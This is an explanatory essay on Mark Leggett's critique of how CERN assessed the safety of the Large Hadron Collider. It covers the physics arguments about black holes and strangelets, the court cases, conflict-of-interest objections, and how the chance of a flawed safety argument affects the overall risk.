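# Mark Leggett's critique of how CERN assessed the safety of the Large Hadron Collider

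## How did CERN decide that the collider was safe?

CERN, the European Organization for Nuclear Research, is an intergovernmental physics laboratory near Geneva. Its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider (LHC), sends two beams of protons in opposite directions round a 27-kilometre underground ring and makes them collide, so that physicists can study what comes out. Some of the time it collides lead nuclei instead. In the years before CERN first switched it on, in September 2008, a few critics, mostly from outside particle physics, argued that the collisions might create something that would destroy the Earth. CERN commissioned two reviews of that question, and the physicists who wrote them, in 2003 and 2008, found no danger. Mark Leggett, an Australian risk researcher, objected to how CERN had reached this conclusion, but he did not calculate that the collider was dangerous. How much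 his objection matters depends partly on how good the physics was.

### The four feared products

Nobody has observed any of the four things the critics worried about. A microscopic black hole would be a speck of matter so dense that nothing too close to it could escape its gravity. Critics feared that one might settle inside the Earth and slowly absorb it. A strangelet would be a small lump of matter containing up, down and strange quarks in roughly equal numbers, whereas ordinary nuclei contain only up and down quarks. On contact, it might turn ordinary nuclei into more of itself.

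Empty space may not be in its lowest-energy state. If it isn't, a violent enough collision might tip a tiny region into a lower state, and this region, called a vacuum bubble, would spread, potentially through the whole universe. A magnetic monopole would be a particle with a north pole or a south pole but not both, and in some theories it would make protons decay as it passed through matter. CERN gives its reasons for dismissing all four dangers on an archived public page, *The safety of the LHC*.

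### The earlier scare on Long Island

Most of this had come up before, in 1999, when Brookhaven National Laboratory on Long Island was about to start the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), which collides gold nuclei. *The Black Hole Case*, a law review article (Johnson 2009), traces the scare to a letter in *Scientific American* from Walter Wagner, who was worried about black holes. Frank Wilczek, a physicist who later won a Nobel Prize, replied that black holes were not credible. He added that the collider might conceivably produce strangelets, but that a strangelet disaster was not plausible. His reply did not ease the fears, and Brookhaven's director asked four physicists, including Wilczek, for a report.

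In *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, Jaffe, Busza and colleagues ruled out black holes because gravity in a RHIC collision was weaker than the nuclear force by a factor of about 10²². For vacuum bubbles, they compared the 2×10¹¹ collisions planned at RHIC with the some 10⁴⁷ comparable natural collisions that have happened in the part of the universe whose effects could have reached us. This put the chance of RHIC setting off a bubble at no more than about 2×10⁻³⁶.

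Strangelets were harder to rule out. One would be dangerous only if strange matter were stable in bulk, small lumps of it could last, a collision could make such a lump, and the lump had a negative charge, since ordinary nuclei repel a positive one. Theory gave reasons to doubt each of these conditions. Further evidence came from the Moon, where iron nuclei from space have struck iron in the surface about 10²⁸ times without converting the Moon into strange matter.

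The evidence from the Moon was weaker than it looked. It is worthless if strangelets form only when gold hits gold, and only at rest. Jaffe and colleagues admitted this, but they thought the assumptions far-fetched and relied on theory instead. Kent (2000), in *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC*, found further ways in which the evidence from cosmic rays could fail, but accepted that the theoretical arguments still held. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* argues more broadly that it is hard to make an argument of this type reassuring enough, and that few people had tried to address the difficulty. The Brookhaven reviewers had declined to attempt a "risk analysis", meaning one that weighs the probability of a disaster against its severity.

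### The reviews of 2003 and 2008

In 2001 several theorists, among them Steven Giddings of the University of California, Santa Barbara, gave a reason to doubt the RHIC answer about black holes. They pointed out that if space has extra dimensions too small for us to notice, gravity could become strong at very short distances. The LHC might then make black holes after all, perhaps one every second.

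CERN's director-general asked a new panel, the LHC Safety Study Group (LSSG), to reassess the collider's safety. The panel's 14-page report was *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC* (Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues, 2003). Five of its six authors worked at institutions in France, Denmark, Britain and Germany, and the sixth, Peter Sonderegger, worked at CERN. They accepted that the new theories implied black holes at the LHC, but answered that any such black holes would vanish at once through Hawking radiation. This is the leakage of particles from black holes that Stephen Hawking predicted in 1974, and it is faster for smaller black holes.

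Nearly all physicists believe in Hawking radiation, but nobody has detected it. In 2004 William Unruh, who had done much to establish the theory, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that it was still an open question whether real black holes emit it. Unruh later told the *New York Times* that the LHC's critics had missed the point and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. Even so, as Johnson argues, CERN now needed a safety case that would hold even if Hawking was wrong.

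In 2007 CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group (LSAG) to update the 2003 review. *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues 2008) came out in June 2008, and the *Journal of Physics G* published it that September. John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann, who worked in CERN's own Theory Division, wrote the review with Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. The June version listed Tkachev under CERN too, with Moscow as the permanent address. The second review was therefore less independent of CERN than the first, and Johnson notes that CERN never presented it as independent.

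Ellis does not seem to have doubted the answer. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Ellis told *Physics World* in 2010 that the safety reviews had no scientific motivation and were a "foregone conclusion".

### The cosmic-ray argument

LSAG's main argument is that cosmic rays already cause collisions at LHC energies. Cosmic rays are particles from space, some with far more energy than any accelerator can supply. If these collisions could make something that destroys planets, they would have made it long ago, and some of the planets that exist today would have been destroyed.

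A cosmic ray hits a target at rest, so most of its energy goes into carrying the debris forward. Only the remainder, the centre-of-mass energy, is available for making new particles. For a proton of energy E striking a stationary proton, it is roughly the square root of 2Em, where m is the proton's rest energy, a little under 10⁹ electronvolts. Two LHC beams of 7 TeV each (one TeV is 10¹² electronvolts) meet head-on, so the full 14 TeV is available. A cosmic ray needs about 10¹⁷ electronvolts to match that, and detectors have recorded some at around 10²⁰.

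Ellis and colleagues then multiply the measured rate of cosmic rays above the threshold, about 5×10⁻¹⁴ per square centimetre per second, by the Earth's surface area and its age of 4.5 billion years. The result is more than 3×10²² hits. About 10¹⁷ proton collisions should occur in each of the LHC's two big detectors over the planned life of the experiments, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about a hundred thousand LHC programmes on the Earth. (CERN gives the public a figure of about a million, but the difference doesn't affect the argument.) The Sun has 10,000 times the Earth's surface area and has undergone the equivalent of about a billion LHC programmes. With some 10¹¹ stars in each of 10¹¹ galaxies, the total for the universe is some 10³¹ programmes, and it grows by more than 10¹³ every second.

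Vacuum bubbles need little further argument, since a bubble that formed billions of years ago would by now have consumed large parts of the visible universe. Monopoles are almost as easy to rule out as a danger. Those that might destroy protons should be far too heavy for the LHC to make. A lighter kind would carry so strong a magnetic charge that the Earth would stop every one that cosmic rays created, so they would have been accumulating in the Earth for billions of years.

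For strangelets, the group relied more on what RHIC had measured since 2000. In eight years of running, RHIC had not produced one. A strangelet, like a nucleus, holds together only weakly, and the fireball from two colliding nuclei is hotter than a trillion degrees. Ellis and colleagues compare the chance of finding a strangelet there to that of making an ice cube in a furnace. LHC collisions would be at least as hot as RHIC's, with protons and neutrons spread more thinly, so strangelets should be even less likely at the LHC than at RHIC.

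### Why slow black holes needed more

This reasoning had a gap concerning black holes. Anything a cosmic ray makes keeps moving forward at nearly the speed of light. At the LHC, the momenta of the two protons largely cancel, so a new particle could emerge slowly enough for the Earth's gravity to hold it. Perhaps cosmic rays have been making dangerous black holes all along, and every one has passed through the Earth and out the other side.

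Giddings and Mangano (2008) tried to close this gap in *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes*. Mangano also sat on LSAG and co-wrote its review, which depended on this paper. Giddings and Mangano first showed that a black hole with an electric charge could not escape in this way, because atoms would slow it down. The Earth would stop one of up to about 7 TeV, and the Sun would stop one of well over 100 TeV. A neutral black hole is affected only by gravity. It would hit roughly one particle while crossing the Earth, and even the Sun might not stop it.

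A black hole could therefore threaten the Earth only if it were stable, contrary to Hawking's prediction, and yet lost its charge by a process that depends on much the same physics as Hawking radiation. Giddings and Mangano knew of no consistent theory in which both things happen. They assumed for the sake of argument that both could, and examined white dwarfs and neutron stars. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with about the mass of the Sun in a ball the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. These stars would stop even a fast neutral black hole, which would then start to grow.

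The paper calculates the fastest a black hole could grow inside the Earth and the slowest it could grow inside a dense star, such as a white dwarf. Both results depend mainly on the distance at which gravity changes from its strong extra-dimensional form to the weak form we know. If that distance is below about 200 ångströms (an ångström is roughly the radius of an atom), a black hole inside the Earth would take longer to do damage than the Sun's remaining lifetime. If it is above about 15 ångströms, black holes produced by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs long before the stars reached the ages that astronomers observe. The two ranges overlap, so no dangerous case falls between them.

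If space and time have seven dimensions in all, the Earth would last at least six billion years, and with eight or more, about a hundred billion. With six, the lower bound drops to tens of thousands of years, so the safety argument also needed evidence from stars. A white dwarf should survive only a few thousand years in that case, but astronomers know of white dwarfs more than a billion years old.

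Only some stars can serve as evidence, because a strong magnetic field drains energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface. Johnson counts just eight white dwarfs in the paper with a suitable mass, field and age. Neutron stars have stronger fields, so for them Giddings and Mangano had to use collisions on companion stars and cosmic neutrinos, which magnetic fields do not affect. This argument is much more complicated than pointing out that the Earth still exists, but it is based on observation and does not depend on Hawking being right that black holes evaporate.

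The astrophysicist Rainer Plaga was not fully persuaded. In August 2008 Plaga argued that some black holes might grow in a way that the evidence from white dwarfs could not rule out, and that very small ones might pass right through the stars. Plaga therefore wanted CERN to raise the collider's energy in steps. Giddings and Mangano answered within three weeks that the first scenario was inconsistent. According to Johnson, they did not reply to the point about size.

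LSAG concluded that there was "no basis for any concerns" about new particles or forms of matter from the LHC, and CERN's Scientific Policy Committee, a body of outside scientists, endorsed the report. Johnson accuses LSAG of overselling the evidence by citing the Earth's survival, even though Giddings and Mangano had conceded that the Earth might not trap neutral black holes. That is a little unfair, because LSAG itself raises the problem of slow collision products and answers it by citing the survival of dense stars. Johnson has a better case on the wording, because Giddings and Mangano had found no risk "of any significance" and LSAG's summary changed this to "no conceivable danger".

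Ellis and colleagues also did not give an overall probability of disaster. The figure of 10³¹ is the number of times nature has run the LHC's whole programme. To derive a probability from it, they would have had to estimate the chance that some step in their reasoning was wrong.

### The case in Hawaii

Critics also went to court, but neither of the American courts that heard them ruled on whether the collider was safe. In March 2008 Walter Wagner, who had written the 1999 letter, and Luis Sancho sued the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the laboratory Fermilab and CERN in federal court in Hawaii. They relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before any "major Federal action" that significantly affects the environment.

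On 26 September 2008, in *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al*, Judge Helen Gillmor of the U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii held that American involvement in the LHC was not a major federal action under the National Environmental Policy Act, so the court had no jurisdiction. The United States had paid $531 million of the $5.84 billion construction cost, less than 10%, and had only a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's Council. Gillmor wrote that the suit reflected "disagreement among scientists" and that the debate concerned more people than physicists, but held that Congress had not passed the act to allow that debate to take place in federal court.

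Wagner appealed and lost on different grounds. In *Luis Sancho, et al v. US Department of Energy, et al* (2010), three judges of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit found that he had no standing to sue, because a speculative fear of future harm is not an injury. They added that the U.S. government did not control the collider and that nobody had properly served CERN with the lawsuit, so a ruling in Wagner's favour would not have affected the collider.

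According to Johnson, opponents had had no more success in Europe by the end of 2009. A Swiss court had dismissed one suit because a treaty gives CERN immunity in Switzerland. A German suit had failed in lower courts and was still before the Federal Constitutional Court. The European Court of Human Rights had refused to halt the start-up, in a short e-mail that gave no reasons.

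## What did Leggett find wrong with the process?

Mark Leggett examined how CERN judged the risk, which none of the courts did. He came to the question from risk research and ethics, not physics. He worked at a centre for ethics, law, justice and government at Griffith University in Queensland, and two years before the LHC started he had published a plan for protecting the world from ten kinds of disaster.

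### The plan of 2006

In *An indicative costed plan for the mitigation of global risks*, Leggett (2006) counted a risk as global if it threatened to destroy civilisation, humanity, life on Earth or the planet itself. Five of the ten risks on the list are natural: a super-eruption, a large asteroid or comet, lava flooding a continent, a massive pulse of cosmic rays, and a bird flu pandemic. Humans would cause the other five: a nuclear war fought with the superpowers' full arsenals; global warming that either released the methane locked in icy deposits or brought on a new ice age; tiny self-copying devices that eat living things; computers or robots that surpass human accomplishment; and scientific experiments that "change the fabric of the universe" in ways "not previously seen in nature".

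Those last words would exclude the LHC from the list if LSAG was right that cosmic rays already cause comparable collisions.

The list was the first of the paper's four main results. The second was that people could develop a response to every risk on it. The third came from checking whether the response to one disaster would still work during another. Solar and wind power are a response to global warming, for example, but they would produce much less, or at least become unreliable, in the long winter after a super-eruption. Geothermal and nuclear energy would work in both situations, and Leggett thought geothermal was probably the safer of the two.

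The fourth result was the total cost, about $67 trillion. Leggett calculated this as 2.2 per cent of gross world product (the combined output of all countries) each year for several decades. He called this surprisingly small, and pointed out that the United States had spent 35 per cent of its national product on the Second World War in 1944. World output in 2006 was roughly $50 trillion, so 2.2 per cent was a little over $1 trillion a year, and paying for the plan at that rate would have taken about sixty years.

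The paper is about what people could do and what it would cost, and none of its four results is an estimate of how likely any of the disasters is. In *The Far Future Argument for Confronting Catastrophic Threats to Humanity*, Baum (2015) called broad surveys of this kind scarce and gave Leggett's as an example.

Lloyd Lueptow, a retired sociologist, writes in *Will Physicists Destroy the World?* that Leggett found a collider accident to be the easiest catastrophe to prevent. Lueptow counts fifteen risks in Leggett's paper, although its abstract names only ten. Preventing a collider accident only requires leaving the machine off. In Baum's own survey, the side benefit of dealing with risky physics experiments is that it saves money.

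But leaving the collider off would also mean losing whatever it might discover, and no budget would include that loss. The physicist Lawrence Krauss, replying to Lueptow, wrote that never performing an experiment whose result we aren't sure of beforehand would be "a recipe for ending scientific discovery". How much the precaution sacrifices depends on how much one values what the collider might find.

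### The review of 2009

The critics who put Leggett's review of the LHC online stored it in a folder for September 2009, under a file name that dates it to 1 September and describes it as a review of the "LSAG process". People often date it to 2008, probably because the LSAG report came out that year. Physics World reported the news of the LSAG report on 23 June 2008, more than fourteen months before Leggett's review. By the time of the review, CERN had switched the collider on, but it was out of action again and its high-energy collisions were still to come, so the review was not too late to matter.

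Outsiders know the contents of Leggett's critique only through summaries by the collider's critics. The most informative is a single sentence in *Communication on LHC Safety directed to CERN*, an open letter that LHC-Kritik, a network of the collider's opponents, wrote in February 2012. It reports Leggett's conclusion that CERN had satisfied "less than a fifth" of the criteria for a modern risk assessment. The letter does not list the criteria or give their source, number or weighting. It also attributes no recommendations to Leggett. Its call for a neutral and multi-disciplinary assessment before any upgrade of the collider is LHC-Kritik's own.

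LHC-Kritik had an interest in a low score. It still had a lawsuit pending at the European Court of Human Rights, according to *CERN plans Mega-particle collider* (2012), the press release in which it published the letter under its English name, LHC-Critique. But the group sent the letter to CERN's management with a link to Leggett's paper, where anyone who doubted the figure could check it, so the score is probably Leggett's.

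It is less clear whether Leggett was scoring all of CERN's work or only LSAG's. The letter applies the score to CERN, but the file name mentions only LSAG. If he scored only LSAG's work, he may have given CERN no credit for the 2003 study or the Scientific Policy Committee's check. In that case, "CERN meets less than a fifth" would be a harsher verdict than the one he reached.

The review does not seem to have circulated widely at first. Lueptow, writing in November 2009, wanted CERN to delay or stop the experiments and collected every argument for doing so that he could find. He cited Leggett's 2006 paper twice but did not cite the review.

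### What the critics added

In March 2010 several groups of critics sent a request to the CERN Council and to the science ministers of CERN's member states. The Lifeboat Foundation's blog post announcing it, *Critical Request to CERN Council and Member States on LHC Risks* (2010), gives two complaints about the LSAG report: that all its authors had a prior interest in the LHC running, and that they were all physicists, although modern guidelines on risk assessment recommend including risk experts and ethicists as well.

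The critics backed their request with assessments by academics at Griffith University, the University of North Dakota and Oxford. The Griffith assessment was presumably Leggett's, but the Lifeboat Foundation does not name him, and it is unclear whether he made either complaint himself.

Both complaints describe LSAG accurately, since its members were all physicists with ties to CERN. It is less clear what difference other experts would have made. An ethicist could not have improved the calculation of how fast a black hole grows inside a white dwarf. But a risk analyst might have pressed LSAG for an overall probability of disaster, and an ethicist might have asked who was entitled to accept that probability on everyone else's behalf.

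### What a score of less than a fifth can mean

If a list has twenty criteria, "less than a fifth" means three at most. An invented example shows how much this can leave open. (The criteria in it are invented too, and are not a guess at Leggett's.)

Suppose a chemical company commissions two safety reports on whether a storage tank might burst, and an inspector marks both against the same twenty criteria. The first report meets only three: it has a glossary, came out on time and lists its authors' qualifications. The second also meets only three: its authors considered every known way for such a tank to fail, compared their conclusions with the records of similar tanks, and had an outside engineer redo the calculations. Both reports score 15 per cent, but anyone living next to the tank should much prefer the second.

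The inspector could try to fix this by giving the important criteria more weight. If those three are worth ten points each and the other seventeen are worth one each, the maximum is 47. The first report now gets 3 points, about 6 per cent, and the second gets 30, about 64 per cent. These scores reflect the two reports better, but they depend on the inspector's choice of weights, and someone who cared more about punctuality would get different numbers. A high score can also mislead. A report could meet nineteen of the twenty criteria, or 95 per cent, but contain a wrong calculation of the pressure, and the tank would burst.

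Both reports are about the same tank, so its chance of bursting is the same whichever one the company reads. A low score is therefore a reason to trust a report's conclusions less, not an estimate of the chance of disaster. How much less to trust them depends on which criteria the report failed to meet and on what other evidence there is. For the LHC there was a good deal of other evidence. Giddings and Mangano had published their calculations, and physicists outside CERN could check them, as Plaga did.

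Most people cannot check an argument about white dwarfs. They have to decide whether to believe the people who make it, so it is reasonable to ask who those people were and who had checked their work. Krauss came close to arguing that the process does not matter if the physics is right, writing in the reply to Lueptow: "Nature, not a majority vote, determines what is false and what is not." That is true, and the ages of white dwarfs do not depend on who employed LSAG's members, but this does not help people who cannot check the argument decide whether to believe it.

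A general list of criteria may also not suit a physics experiment. In *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research*, Eric Johnson, who also wrote *The Black Hole Case*, argues that traditional risk assessment has several problems when applied to cutting-edge experiments. One such problem could be the lack of a failure record. An engineer assessing a dam can look up how often similar dams have failed, but there is no comparable record for planetary disasters caused by colliders. If such a record were one of the criteria, even a safe collider would lose the point.

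Johnson still thinks that courts, though outsiders to physics, can and must evaluate such risks, using qualitative reasoning where numbers are lacking. Johnson also warns in the same chapter that people can shield an experiment from challenge by manipulating how they frame the questions of risk. A general list might therefore be unfair to CERN on some points but still reveal an omission that physicists, working to their own standards, would have missed. Without the individual marks, nobody can tell how much of Leggett's score reflects unfair points and how much reflects such omissions.

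The critics did not turn the score into a probability either. When a reader asked in the comments under the press release how large they thought the danger was, LHC-Critique answered that it did not openly support any particular estimate and that no concrete calculation of the existential risk from the LHC existed. But elsewhere in the thread it wrote that many "pragmatic critics" thought the risk might not be far below 1 per cent. It also repeated guesses by Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist who had compared switching on the collider to Russian roulette, with odds of one in six, and Walter Wagner, who had once said 50:50, perhaps not altogether seriously. The group did not derive any of these figures from Leggett's review.

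The reader then pointed out that the critics were making two arguments. Some claimed to know that the collider was dangerous, and wanted CERN to turn it off until somebody proved them wrong. Others claimed only that nobody knew how large the risk was, and wanted a safety conference to find out. Leggett's score could support the second argument but not the first.

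## Did CERN's answers meet the objection?

CERN made its main defence of the collider before Leggett wrote his review, so it cannot be a reply to him. According to CERN Courier's *CERN Council looks forward to imminent start-up of the LHC* (2008), the Council received the LSAG report and the Scientific Policy Committee's (SPC) verdict on 20 June 2008. CERN switched the machine on that September, and Leggett's review came a year later.

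*Safety of the LHC*, a recent version of CERN's public safety page, does not mention Leggett, although one would expect to find any direct answer to him there. It names Otto Rössler and Rainer Plaga and explains why physicists reject their arguments. Rössler and Plaga had made claims about black holes, which a physicist can try to refute with a calculation, but a calculation could not answer Leggett's complaint about who had done the calculating.

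The critics put that complaint to CERN in March 2010. They asked for a neutral assessment by people from several disciplines, and for new experiments to test whether cosmic-ray collisions really resemble the LHC's. They also asked CERN not to raise the energy in big jumps without first analysing the results so far. CERN was due to triple the record collision energy on 30 March. On 27 March, the Lifeboat Foundation reported that CERN had replied. By its account, CERN had ignored the critics' studies and repeated that the operators were satisfied and that a Nobel laureate in physics (presumably Gerard 't Hooft, who sat on the SPC) agreed. This is only the critics' side. In February 2012 LHC-Kritik wrote to CERN's management again, this time citing Leggett's score, but it is unclear whether CERN replied.

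### The case for CERN's reviews

CERN's best answer to the charge that it judged its own safety is that outsiders checked the assessment. The President of the Council, which represents CERN's member governments, asked CERN's Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) for "an independent opinion" on LSAG's conclusions. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* names the five physicists who formed the panel: Peter Braun-Munzinger, Matteo Cavalli-Sforza, 't Hooft, Bryan Webber and Fabio Zwirner. They examined both the LSAG report and the paper by Giddings and Mangano that it relied on. In a press release just before the first beam, CERN (2008) said that all 20 members of the SPC, none of them on CERN's staff, had agreed with the panel.

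Anonymous reviewers also examined the Giddings and Mangano paper for *Physical Review D*. Committees of the American and German physical societies endorsed LSAG's conclusions. In their own analysis, three physicists in Frankfurt and Darmstadt, Benjamin Koch, Marcus Bleicher and Horst Stöcker, worked through the possible histories of a black hole made at the LHC and found that no physically sensible one ended in disaster.

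The evidence was public. Astronomers had measured the ages of white dwarfs for reasons unrelated to the collider, and any physicist could use those ages to redo the argument. This is a strong answer to anyone who suspects that CERN made up its reassurance.

The review by CERN's Scientific Policy Committee (SPC) is a weaker answer to Leggett's kind of objection. The committee's members came from outside CERN, but they worked in particle physics. Johnson describes their ordinary job as judging the scientific merit of CERN's work and recommending research programmes to the Council. The Council therefore asked its own advisers on research to judge whether its biggest experiment was safe. They may well have been the best people to ask, but they had a stake in the answer.

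They also gave their opinion late. By the Council meeting in June 2008, five of the collider's eight sectors were at or close to their operating temperature of 1.9 degrees above absolute zero. A panel that found a serious problem then would have had to tell twenty governments to stop a machine they had already paid for.

### Experts with something to gain

Francesco Calogero, a theoretical physicist in Rome, had warned about both problems seven years earlier. He had run the Pugwash Conferences, an organisation of scientists concerned with nuclear weapons that shared the 1995 Nobel Peace Prize. In *Might a laboratory experiment destroy planet Earth?*, Calogero (2001) argued that only experts could reliably judge such a risk, and that they should have no stake in the experiment. But the people who know most about an experiment are often the keenest to see its results. He also wanted the judgement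 made before so much had been spent on an experiment that cancelling it became hard to contemplate.

Calogero proposed getting around the dilemma by using two teams. A blue team would try to assess the danger objectively, and a red team would try as hard as it could to show that the experiment was dangerous, using sound science. Each would then criticise the other's work. This gives some of the experts a different interest, so it doesn't require experts with no interests, who may not exist. CERN never appointed a red team, and Plaga, who came closest to doing the job, was a volunteer.

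Calogero was not seriously worried about the collisions, because he trusted the experts who said they were safe. His conversations with colleagues bothered him more. Many seemed to care more about public relations than about complete objectivity, and some dismissed the matter with jokes. A few of the same physicists insisted that molecular biologists needed outside oversight because the dangers in that field were real.

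The American judge Richard Posner made a similar complaint about the Brookhaven review in his 2004 book *Catastrophe*. According to Kapusta's *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008), Posner thought the four reviewers had strong motives to make sure the experiments went ahead. He wanted Congress to consider a federal board that could forbid research posing an undue risk to human survival.

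Joseph Kapusta, a physicist who later joined one of the LHC experiments, answered that the reviewers were not a clique. As far as he knew, the two experimentalists had never belonged to the same collaboration, and the two theorists had not written a research paper together before the report. He added that physicists enjoy challenging one another's calculations. That shows the reviewers were independent of each other, but Posner was worried about their ties to the collider. Johnson, drawing on Posner's research, says that three of the four went on to do experiments there, though Kapusta notes that Posner counts the theorist Frank Wilczek as an experimentalist. Another reply to Posner, *Are accelerators dangerous?*, attributes his opinion to a fear of large calamities. This explains away the judge's view by his psychology, much as he had explained away the physicists' views by their interests.

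Kapusta is right that physicists criticise each other, as the Brookhaven review shows. Its first version gave an upper limit of one in 5,000 on the chance of catastrophe, under one set of assumptions, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". As Johnson recounts, the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent objected, and the reviewers lowered the limit to one in 50,000 and withdrew the remark about comfort. Johnson concludes that physicists were comfortable with a one-in-5,000 risk of destroying the Earth. This is too harsh, because the figure was an upper limit under pessimistic assumptions, not an estimate. But most people would want a much lower limit, and the objection had to come from someone outside the project.

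Johnson compares CERN to a drug company trying to sell a drug on the word of five employees, who relied in turn on a paper by one of them and a scientist about to take up a visiting post at the company. Johnson thinks this would be a huge scandal and sees no reason to exempt particle physics from the usual rules. The comparison leaves out the SPC but describes LSAG and the Giddings and Mangano paper fairly.

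Johnson also describes the outcomes facing a physicist with private doubts. A physicist who speaks up will look foolish if nothing happens, and will be proved right only briefly if the Earth is destroyed. If the physicist gets the collider shut down, colleagues will blame the physicist for ruining the best experiment of their lives, and there will be no way to prove that the doubts were right. The only good outcome is to have supported a collider that turned out to be harmless.

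None of this requires anyone to lie. Johnson cites a search for free quarks (particles with a fraction of an electron's charge) in which the calculations matched the expected charges very well. The match disappeared when the researchers added a random offset to the data and removed it only after finishing the calculations, so that they could not tell in advance what result they would get. If wanting a result can skew a calculation about quarks, it could presumably skew one about black holes too.

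Cartlidge (2010) wrote in *Law and the end of the world* that those at CERN had never doubted the LHC's safety. John Ellis told Cartlidge that the reviews were a "foregone conclusion", but also accepted that the community had a right to expect CERN to demonstrate that its arguments were valid. CERN did have that duty, and LSAG took trouble over it, but demonstrating that the LHC was safe is a different task from finding out whether it was.

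### Why CERN would not give a number

CERN also avoided saying how small the risk was. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* describes a talk that Ellis gave at the laboratory in August 2008. An audience member remarked that Ellis had "very wisely" not used the word "probability", and Ellis agreed. The questioner reasoned that critics could use any probability, however small, to argue against the collider because the harm would be so enormous. CERN's chief scientific officer, Jos Engelen, had told the *New Yorker* in 2007 that officials were instructed to say the probability was zero, not very small.

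Physicists have a respectable reason to be cautious about quoting an upper limit on a risk. If they can show only that the risk is below one in a million, people may take one in a million as the estimate, although the true figure could be far lower. Calogero similarly points out that a high upper limit may mean only that the argument behind it is weak. But the instruction Engelen described went beyond caution, since nobody had shown that the probability was zero.

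Engelen defended it with the example of a pen, which under quantum mechanics has some tiny chance of falling straight through a table. Nobody has ever seen this happen, and he argued that telling the public the chance is "not identical to zero" only confuses them. Johnson calls this a straw man, because the critics were relying on published theories in which the LHC would make black holes, not on the fact that anything is possible in quantum mechanics.

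Calogero, by contrast, named an acceptable risk. An asteroid big enough to end human life hits the Earth about once in a hundred million years. Calogero thought a man-made risk should be smaller than that, perhaps ten thousand times smaller, or one in a trillion per year. The figure is debatable, but CERN gave no overall probability, so nobody could say whether the LHC met it.

### What a flawed process does to the risk

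Complaints about process matter because the process affects how likely the safety argument is to be wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg expressed this as a formula in *Probing the Improbable* (2008). They worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and their paper was presumably the Oxford assessment that the critics sent to the Council in 2010.

Let X be the disaster, and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. Then

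P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|¬A)P(¬A)

The first term covers the case where the argument is sound. It includes P(X|A), the chance of disaster in that case, which is the only thing a safety report can calculate. The second term covers the case where the argument has failed, and multiplies the chance of failure, P(¬A), by the chance of disaster in that case, P(X|¬A).

Suppose, for illustration, that a report puts the risk at 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion, but there is a 10⁻⁴ chance that its argument is unsound, and a 10⁻³ chance of disaster if it is. The first term is then about 10⁻⁹ and the second is 10⁻³ × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁷, so the total is about 10⁻⁷, a hundred times the stated risk.

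Nearly all of that total comes from the possibility of a mistake, so better physics would barely reduce it. If the report's stated risk fell from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁴⁰, the total would fall by only about 1 per cent. If a good outside check cut the chance of a mistake from 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻⁵, however, the total would fall to about 10⁻⁸, and if wishful thinking raised that chance to 10⁻³, the total would rise to about 10⁻⁶. This is the best reason to take complaints like Leggett's seriously, even if one believes the physics.

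To gauge how often careful arguments fail, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between one in a thousand and one in a hundred papers if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the top ones. Those figures come from biomedical research, and physicists may err less often, but they also make serious mistakes, even when they know the stakes. In 1954 the designers of the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb predicted a yield of 4 to 8 megatons because they had overlooked a reaction involving one form of lithium. The actual yield was 15 megatons, and the fallout killed a Japanese fisherman.

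In 2007 one of the LHC's magnet units exploded during a test because the designers had missed what the director of Fermilab, the American laboratory that built it, called "some very simple balance of forces". Four engineering reviews between 1998 and 2002 had missed it as well. The episode shows that repeated reviews can add little assurance if the reviewers all look at a problem in the same way, although a fault in a magnet is different from an error in an argument about white dwarfs.

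Ord and colleagues asked what one would have to believe to call the risk acceptable. They did not estimate the probability of a disaster or conclude that the LHC was dangerous. With 6.5 billion people alive, a limit of 1,000 expected deaths means that the second term, the chance of a flawed argument multiplied by the chance of disaster given a flaw, must stay below about 1.5 × 10⁻⁷. If the chance of a flawed argument is 10⁻⁴, the chance of disaster given a flaw must be under 0.15 per cent, and they thought it overly bold to assume this without a substantive argument. They concluded that LSAG's report should not be the final word and that an interdisciplinary group should do more work. The invented numbers above would just meet the 1,000-death limit, at about 650 expected deaths, but that count leaves out future generations, and whether a physics experiment may carry such a risk is not a question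 for physicists alone.

A defender of CERN can reply that the case for the LHC's safety rests on several arguments. If two arguments are independent and each has a one-in-a-hundred chance of being wrong, the chance that both are wrong is one in ten thousand. A third such argument would make it one in a million. Ord and colleagues accept this principle and commend Giddings and Mangano for using it. The first argument is that any black holes the LHC produced should evaporate. The second is that the Earth's survival is evidence that black holes that last but keep their charge are harmless. The third is that the survival of old white dwarfs is evidence that those that last and lose their charge are harmless too.

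Multiplying the chances this way assumes that no single mistake would undermine several arguments at once. Calogero had warned that, for strangelets, one gap in the theory could spoil several reassuring estimates together. With black holes, the overlap between the first two arguments helps CERN. Evaporation and the loss of charge depend on much the same physics, so if Hawking was wrong about one he was probably wrong about the other, and the black holes would keep their charge. The third argument relies on different evidence, but the same two authors worked it out, and Johnson doubts that many people have both the training and the incentive to check it thoroughly. The Frankfurt analysis therefore helped CERN's case more than another endorsement would have. Ord and colleagues think that having other people reproduce a result is the most effective way to remove many errors.

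Some people objected that, by the formula's logic, nobody could prove that it is safe to drop a pencil, because any argument can be wrong. Ord and colleagues answered that there is no plausible way for dropping a pencil to destroy the world, so not dropping it is just as likely to be disastrous, and the two risks cancel out. The same answer applies to Engelen's pen. The collider was different because physicists had proposed a way it might make black holes, even if there were good reasons to think them harmless.

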